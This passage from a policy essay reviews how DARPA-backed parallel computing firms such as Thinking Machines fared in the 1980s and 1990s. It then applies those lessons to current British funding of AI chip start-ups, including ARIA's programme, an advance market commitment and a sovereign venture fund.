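Critics could point to Thinking Machines as the company that federal support had spoiled. In *The Rise and Fall of Thinking Machines*, Taubes (1995) writes that the company began without a business plan and built its first machine, the CM-1, for AI laboratories, few of which could afford the price of about $5 million. The CM-1 could not run Fortran, the usual language of scientific computing. Taubes counts seven sales, most of them subsidized by DARPA, while Roland and Shiman count a dozen by the summer of 1987, about half of them to DARPA.

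The CM-2 could run Fortran, and the company moved towards scientific customers. *Thinking Machines Corporation*, a student paper written at MIT, reports that the company's publicity mentioned artificial intelligence in about 1986 but only "business and science" in 1989. That year the company made its first profit, $700,000 on revenue of $45 million. It then signed a ten-year lease at about $37 a square foot, when the software company Lotus was paying $8 nearby, and hired another 120 people.

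Thinking Machines' managers argued for 18 months before agreeing to build the next machine, the CM-5, from commodity microprocessors. The company announced it in October 1991, but the chips it wanted were late, and some customers received machines with slower chips. American Express had bought two Connection Machines, but Thinking Machines only discussed creating a group to serve businesses and never formed one. Sheryl Handler, the chief executive, also turned down mergers and a public share offering.

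Taubes says DARPA's subsidies had provided a fifth of the company's revenue by August 1991, when the *Wall Street Journal* exposed them, and that the Bush administration then cut them off. GAO's list suggests a smaller and less abrupt change. The listed prices for Connection Machine placements and upgrades up to January 1993 total about $30 million, of which DARPA itself paid about half. The list also includes three CM-5s, worth $10.6 million in all, that DARPA placed after the supposed cut-off.

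Thinking Machines' revenue peaked at $92 million in 1992, but the company lost $17 million that year and $20 million the next. Sun and IBM considered a partnership but withdrew because of its debts, which included $36 million in future rent. Thinking Machines filed for bankruptcy protection on 17 August 1994 and later re-emerged as a software company. Roland and Shiman put its total sales at 150 machines in one passage and 125 in another, so the 24 machines DARPA placed were between 16 and 19 percent of the total.

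Taubes blames the managers. Jacek Myczkowski, a vice president of the reorganized company, largely agreed. In *SunExpert* magazine's *Thinking Machines Returns* (1996), he recalled a belief that good engineering would sell itself, but he also said that the company had been selling big, expensive systems when small, cheap ones could do almost as well. Roland and Shiman add that many Connection Machines seem to have stood idle for lack of software. They also suggest that Hillis pursued a teraflops machine and neglected what customers needed, perhaps under pressure from Squires. If so, DARPA did harm as an influential customer whose goal differed from other customers' needs, which is a more specific charge than favouritism.

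### What became of the other firms

If DARPA's support protected its favourites at their rivals' expense, the favourites should have outlasted the rivals, but if it made them complacent, the rivals should have done better. The table compares four firms that DARPA backed heavily with six that it backed little, late or not at all.

| Firm | Design | Federal support | Exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines | SIMD, then MIMD | DARPA development contracts; 24 placements | Bankruptcy in 1994; turned to software |
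| Intel's supercomputer division | MIMD, distributed memory | DARPA development contracts; 44 placements | Intel closed it later in the 1990s |
| BBN | MIMD, shared memory | DARPA development contracts; some placements | Gave up its computer business in 1991 |
| Encore | MIMD, shared memory | DARPA development contract; some placements | Left massively parallel computing by 1993 |
| Kendall Square Research | MIMD, shared memory | DARPA money for two upgrades | Accounting scandal; out of the business by 1995 |
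| MasPar | SIMD | DARPA purchasing arrangement from 1993 | Turned to software in 1996 |
| nCUBE | MIMD, distributed memory | Federal customers, but no DARPA placements | Turned to video servers in the 1990s |
| ETA Systems | Vector | Sales to federally funded centres | Control Data, its parent, closed it in 1989 |
| Cray Computer | Vector | One order from a federal laboratory, cancelled in 1991 | Bankruptcy in March 1995 |
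| Cray Research | Vector, later also MIMD | Many federal customers; a late DARPA contract | Silicon Graphics bought it in 1996 |

By the end of the decade, none of the ten firms was still an independent supercomputer maker, whether or not DARPA had backed it.

Favouritism is a poor explanation for several of these exits. ETA closed before DARPA placed its first Touchstone. Cray Computer, which Seymour Cray founded after leaving Cray Research, tried to make very fast processors from gallium arsenide, a brittle material that was hard to manufacture. Smith (1995), in *Cash-Starved Cray Computer Closes, Seeks Chapter 11*, reports that its machine was late and that Cray Research was selling one of similar speed at about the same time. Private funding did not guarantee discipline either. Willie Schatz wrote in *Upside* magazine (1996) that IBM may have put as much as $250 million into Supercomputer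 Systems, which never sold a machine. Kendall Square, the firm Bell advised, failed after disclosing accounting irregularities.

Cheap commodity microprocessors explain more of the pattern. Bell estimated in 1992 that a dollar bought four to ten times as much peak speed in simply packaged microprocessors as in the specialized circuits of a vector supercomputer. By 1995, Smith wrote, a processor in a typical shared-memory machine cost a few tens of thousands of dollars, compared with about two million for the older kind. A small company that designed its own processor had to recover the design cost from sales of a few dozen machines, while a workstation maker could spread it over many thousands. Kendall Square, nCUBE, MasPar and both vector newcomers faced this problem.

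Intel's machines and the CM-5 already used commodity processors, so they faced a different threat. Buyers could get the same kind of chip in a smaller machine with a few dozen processors and one shared memory. Such a machine could run more of their existing software and was fast enough for many jobs. Because thousands of processors were hard to program, smaller machines built from cheap microprocessors were stronger competitors, and GAO's criticism of DARPA's software effort is strongest on this point.

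The end of the Cold War hurt firms with military customers. Schatz partly blames defence cuts for the fall in revenue at Convex, a maker of smaller supercomputers, from $231.8 million in 1992 to $144.2 million in 1994. But the federal programme still planned to spend about $796 million on high-performance computing in fiscal year 1993, and Smith reported rising sales of scientific machines priced below $2 million. Spending on the most expensive machines was falling faster than spending in the field as a whole. Poor management explains why particular firms, above all Thinking Machines and Kendall Square, fell when they did, but it cannot explain ten exits.

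Bell's forecasts had mixed results. He had advised the government to wait for a teraflops machine, predicting that the price would fall from $50 million or more in 1992 to about $40 million by 1995. The Department of Energy ordered one in 1995 for $46 million, so he was nearly right about the price. But he had said that Intel's supercomputer business would never succeed, and Intel was the supplier. He had also told McCormack that no one could effectively use more than about 30 processors, and the machine had about 9,000.

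Ten firms are enough to reject the claim that DARPA's favour decided who survived, but not to establish whether it hastened the exits. DARPA did not choose companies at random, even Cray Research depended on federal customers, and all ten firms left, so there are no survivors to compare them with. Federal buying might also have hurt the favoured firms by sheltering them from ordinary customers, and hurt their rivals by taking sales from them. Testing that would require knowing which laboratories would have bought a Kendall Square or nCUBE machine if DARPA had not offered them a different one. GAO collected complaints of this kind but did not count lost sales.

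The choice of firms matters too. Bell argued that DARPA's development contracts had never created a lasting company. By 1995 Tera Computer, a Seattle start-up, had received more than $18 million from DARPA and had not built a prototype. In 2000 Tera bought the Cray supercomputer business from Silicon Graphics and took the name Cray.

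## What the case can tell governments that back AI hardware

A government that wants new AI hardware can fund research on several designs, promise to buy from new makers, take a stake in a company, or buy computing time and give it to researchers. DARPA funded rival designs throughout Strategic Computing. It also combined early buying with free access by placing machines with researchers, usually machines from makers it had already backed. It did not take shares in those makers. The British government now does all four, and has done three of them for a single company in little more than two years.

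### The current schemes

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British agency modelled on DARPA, pays for research on several designs. It began its Scaling Compute programme in 2024, hoping to make large-scale AI more than 1,000 times cheaper. Teams applied through a public call, ARIA's *Scaling compute* (2024), which set technical measures for tasks such as matrix multiplication. According to Tech.eu's *Fractile receives £5M from ARIA Scaling Compute programme* (2024), 12 projects shared almost £50 million. ARIA can move money away from work that fails, and the chair's letter in its *Annual Report + Accounts 2025–26* treats this as part of good stewardship.

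ARIA has also put £50 million into a Scaling Inference Lab, where engineers build new parts into full racks of equipment and run real models on them. (Inference means running a trained AI model.) ARIA's *Scaling Compute* (2026) describes a plan for a new rack every six months. CommonAI, a community interest company, runs the lab and selects the partners, who must contribute money or technical work. ARIA does not always hold a competition. ARIA (2026) listed a £5 million, 15-month contract for the fourth rack's partner, to be selected by "market assessment", and the contract went to Lumai, an Oxford company that computes with light.

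The promise to buy is the UK's advance market commitment for AI chips. The UK government's *A decisive shift to power British AI* defines such a commitment as a binding promise to buy a product that nobody yet sells, provided it meets specifications agreed beforehand. The chips have to outperform the best current hardware. The UK government (2025) first offered up to £100 million. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology raised the sum to £150 million in its *UK AI Hardware Plan* (2026), with awards due that summer.

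In December, three British start-ups, Fractile, OLIX and Lumai, won contracts worth £146.8 million in total, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *British AI hardware pioneers backed with over £140 million in further support* (2026). Their chips will go into a £750 million public supercomputer, the first part of which should open in early 2028. In principle, an advance market commitment ends automatically if the hardware misses the specification, because the government then owes nothing for it.

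The UK buys stakes in companies through a £500 million venture fund called Sovereign AI, which invested in OLIX in August 2026 and in Fractile in November. Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and British Business Bank invest in British firm* (2026) puts Fractile's November funding round at more than £500 million and the company's value at more than £5 billion, with private investors including CapitalG, which belongs to Google's parent company. A fund like this pays cash for shares and can stop only by selling them or not investing in the next round. By contrast, the US government took about 10 percent of Intel, an old and struggling company, in August 2025, largely in exchange for grants it had already awarded.

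Computing time is the easiest support to stop, because the funder can decline to renew an allocation. The UK's AI Research Resource gives researchers, small companies and public bodies free use of government-funded supercomputers, and DSIT decides who gets access. DSIT's *AIRR Expansion AI Cloud Compute* (February 2026) outlines a purchase of cloud computing worth £250 million including tax, to run until March 2029. One contractor would buy the time from several cloud companies. In the United States, the Department of Energy's Argonne National Laboratory has machines from several of Nvidia's smaller rivals. According to ALCF's *AI Testbed*, researchers can submit project proposals for time on hardware from Cerebras, Graphcore and Groq, and can use a SambaNova machine through a shared online service.

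### Stage the money

Squires, Bell and the federal auditors judged the machines of their own time, so applying their advice to today's chips is an inference. Eric Gilliam comes closest to making the comparison, since he wrote his study for programme managers at agencies like DARPA.

Squires wanted to fund several designs, change one technology at a time and release more money only to the projects that worked. ARIA's lab follows nearly the same rule about change, whether or not it got the idea from him. Each rack incorporates "one unproven technology", according to ARIA's *Scaling Compute*, and the engineers compare the whole system with commercial ones. Gilliam notes that DARPA similarly compared its more adventurous designs with the Butterfly, because that machine was further along than the others and could run programs written in familiar ways. ARIA's racks face a harder comparison because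 commercial AI systems improve every year.

Gilliam's account of the ILLIAC IV contains a good argument against funding in stages. DARPA first offered the machine's designer, Daniel Slotnick, a small study, and he refused. His previous parallel computer, at Westinghouse, had lost its funding after its main sponsor in the Defense Department drowned and the replacement did not back it in the same way. Slotnick demanded $2 million at the outset and a contract for $10 million as proof that DARPA was serious, and he got both. A start-up that needs several years to design a chip has the same worry that support will end too soon, and so do its investors. A binding promise to buy the chip addresses that worry better than a series of small grants.

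The drawback of a binding promise is that the buyer has to fix the test early. ARIA found that its targets moved as commercial hardware and AI methods advanced, so it introduced continuous benchmarking. The government signed its chip contracts in 2026 for a machine that opens in 2028. If the specifications refer to the best hardware of 2026, ordinary chips may already exceed them when the new chips arrive. The National Security Agency's Project THOTH had this problem before it had chosen a design. A contract could avoid it by tying the required performance to the hardware on sale at delivery, but the start-ups would then bear more of the risk.

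Changing one thing at a time also has drawbacks. Gilliam thinks that changing many things at once, as the ILLIAC IV did, can be the right choice early in a field, when existing designs are far from what is physically possible. ARIA itself observes that a gain in one component may vanish, or become much more valuable, in a full rack. A processor that needs a new kind of memory to perform well could look mediocre in a rack where everything else is standard.

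DSIT has at least divided its purchases. After the first £150 million, it plans to spend another £250 million on specialised chips for the supercomputer's second phase, in the financial year 2029/30. Under Squires's rule, it would have to refuse that money to a company whose first chips had disappointed, even a British company partly owned by the government.

### Let users choose, or buy from many makers

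Gordon Bell wanted scientists to control the funding and choose their own machines. In his interview with McCormack, he said he would rather pay for eight machines of 128 processors than one of 1,000, because more students and researchers would learn to use them. The big machines also rarely ran as single computers. Bell said users of Caltech's roughly 500-processor machine mostly divided it into four or five parts, none with more than 100 processors.

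The AI Research Resource meets only half of Bell's demand. Its users pay nothing, but DSIT chooses the hardware, and a researcher who dislikes it cannot use the allocation on another maker's machine. Argonne's testbed comes closer, because researchers can apply for the machine that suits their problem, although the laboratory chooses which machines to offer. The British cloud purchase could come closer still if users are allowed to pick the type of chip. DSIT could then see which machines researchers return to, which is better evidence than a manufacturer's peak speed.

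The General Accounting Office accepted that the government would buy machines, but wanted it to buy from more makers, get better performance data and pay more attention to system software. Argonne's testbed does well by this standard. ALCF, the computing facility that runs it, says the testbed's purpose is to evaluate the usability and performance of AI programs on the different accelerators.

The UK's record is more mixed. It chose three suppliers with different designs, where DARPA's placements had favoured two. But all three are British, and the Cabinet Office's *Over £300 million of investment delivered in six months to reindustrialise Britain* (2026) lists the contracts under the heading "Buying British". The government also owned shares in two of the suppliers when it announced the contracts, whereas DARPA had only its reputation at stake in Thinking Machines. The shareholdings may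 not have influenced the awards, but they give the government a financial reason to be lenient if a chip is late or slow, and to keep quiet about poor results. It could guard against this cheaply by publishing how each chip performs on researchers' own work, alongside results from an ordinary commercial system.

DSIT's *Expression of Interest* (2026), a notice to institutions that might house the supercomputer, lists a software layer to coordinate the different chips but gives it no separate sum. It divides the £750 million into £150 million for the advance market commitment, £250 million for later specialised chips, and £350 million for established makers' equipment, the data centre and related infrastructure. The makers will presumably supply their own compilers and tools, but Squires required the same of his contractors, and that did not prevent the software shortage the auditors found.

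### Build a technology base

Roland and Shiman complain that DARPA never integrated its programme. This suggests that governments could aim only to build a broad technology base and leave others to combine the parts.

Parts of the British plan fit this well. DSIT is putting £80 million into skills, including a £12 million centre for doctoral training in chip design and undergraduate bursaries that will rise from 300 a year to 500. Engineers can take those skills to another employer if their start-up fails. ARIA's lab favours open interfaces, so that one company's components can work with another's, much as Strategic Computing let its contractors use each other's technology.

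The rest of the plan is more ambitious. DSIT describes a "pipeline" from research through testing and government purchase to global sales, and its first aim is to build globally competitive AI hardware companies in the UK. Ministers speak of winning 5 percent of a trillion-dollar market. The DARPA case gives little support for that hope. Strategic Computing's techniques stayed in use and its people went on to useful careers, but the companies it backed most heavily left the business. The techniques also spread beyond the places where DARPA had paid for them, which matters much more to a government that wants a domestic industry than to one that only wants better computers.

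### Ten bets and one shock

Backing several designs protects a government less if the designs can fail for the same reason. If a government funds ten projects, each with an independent 10 percent chance of success, the chance that all ten fail is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35 percent. That leaves about a 65 percent chance of at least one success.

Now suppose that half the time a common shock sinks all ten projects, and that otherwise each has a 20 percent chance of success. Each project's overall chance is still 10 percent, and the average number of successes is still one, but the successes are bunched together in the cases without a shock. In those cases, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89 percent, so the overall chance is about 45 percent.

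Extra projects help much less when the shock is included. With twenty independent projects, the chance of at least one success rises to 88 percent. With the shock, it rises only to 49 percent, and adding more projects can't raise it above 50 percent.

Cheap commodity microprocessors hurt parallel computer makers with very different designs, but did much less damage to the techniques those companies used. DARPA's investments would therefore have looked more diversified to a government that counted the surviving techniques rather than the surviving companies.

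The three British winners use different technologies, but all of them sell inference hardware, so a much better graphics chip, a change in how AI models work or a fall in AI spending could hurt all three at once. ARIA's portfolio is less exposed. One of its racks is for testing optical switches that could connect many kinds of processor. Another is for getting useful work from cheap and older graphics chips, an approach that might even benefit from a glut of chips. A funder who wants to spread risk should pick some projects whose success depends on different future conditions.

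### What has changed since the 1980s

Government was a main customer for the largest parallel machines, but private companies now spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on computing for AI, which weakens the warning that public buying distorts the market. Contracts worth £146.8 million cannot free three companies from the need for commercial customers for long. Fractile alone raised more than three times that amount in one round.

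The same figures raise the question of why such companies need public orders. DSIT says new makers struggle to find a first customer and a real system in which to prove their chips, and it expects most of the sales to come later, from big commercial data centres. The government's order would then serve mainly as a reference, as DARPA's award did when Thinking Machines sought money from private investors. The auditors' case for performance data is therefore stronger than it was in 1993, because commercial buyers can learn little from a public trial if nobody publishes the results.

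Demand for AI is also proven. Squires had to assume that users would come once the machines existed, whereas an inference chip can run popular models on the day it arrives, and its buyers can measure the cost of each answer. This strengthens the case for staged funding, because a funder can base each stage's test on work that customers already pay for. It weakens the argument for leaving integration to others, because ARIA's lab joins new parts to models that already work, while DARPA was trying to join its computers to intelligent software that nobody knew how to write.

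Nvidia's software is the difference that a new chip maker will find hardest to overcome. Developers have spent almost twenty years writing programs and tools for CUDA, the company's system for programming its chips, and a rival chip has to run them without much rewriting. This strengthens the auditors' advice about software. It also means that whether to follow Bell's advice depends on a government's goals. Researchers free to spend public money as they liked would mostly buy time on Nvidia's chips, and Bell would not have minded. When McCormack suggested that some users might need only an ordinary workstation, Bell agreed and added, "if it dies, it dies." A government that only wants its scientists to have good computers can take the same view, but one that wants new chip makers will have to pay to move existing programs to their machines.

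The economics of chip design have changed less. Nvidia's graphics chips now have the advantage of scale that commodity microprocessors had in the 1990s. Google and Amazon can afford to design their own AI chips because their data centres use them in huge numbers. A start-up has no customer that large, and its share of a £150 million order is far too small to make up for that.
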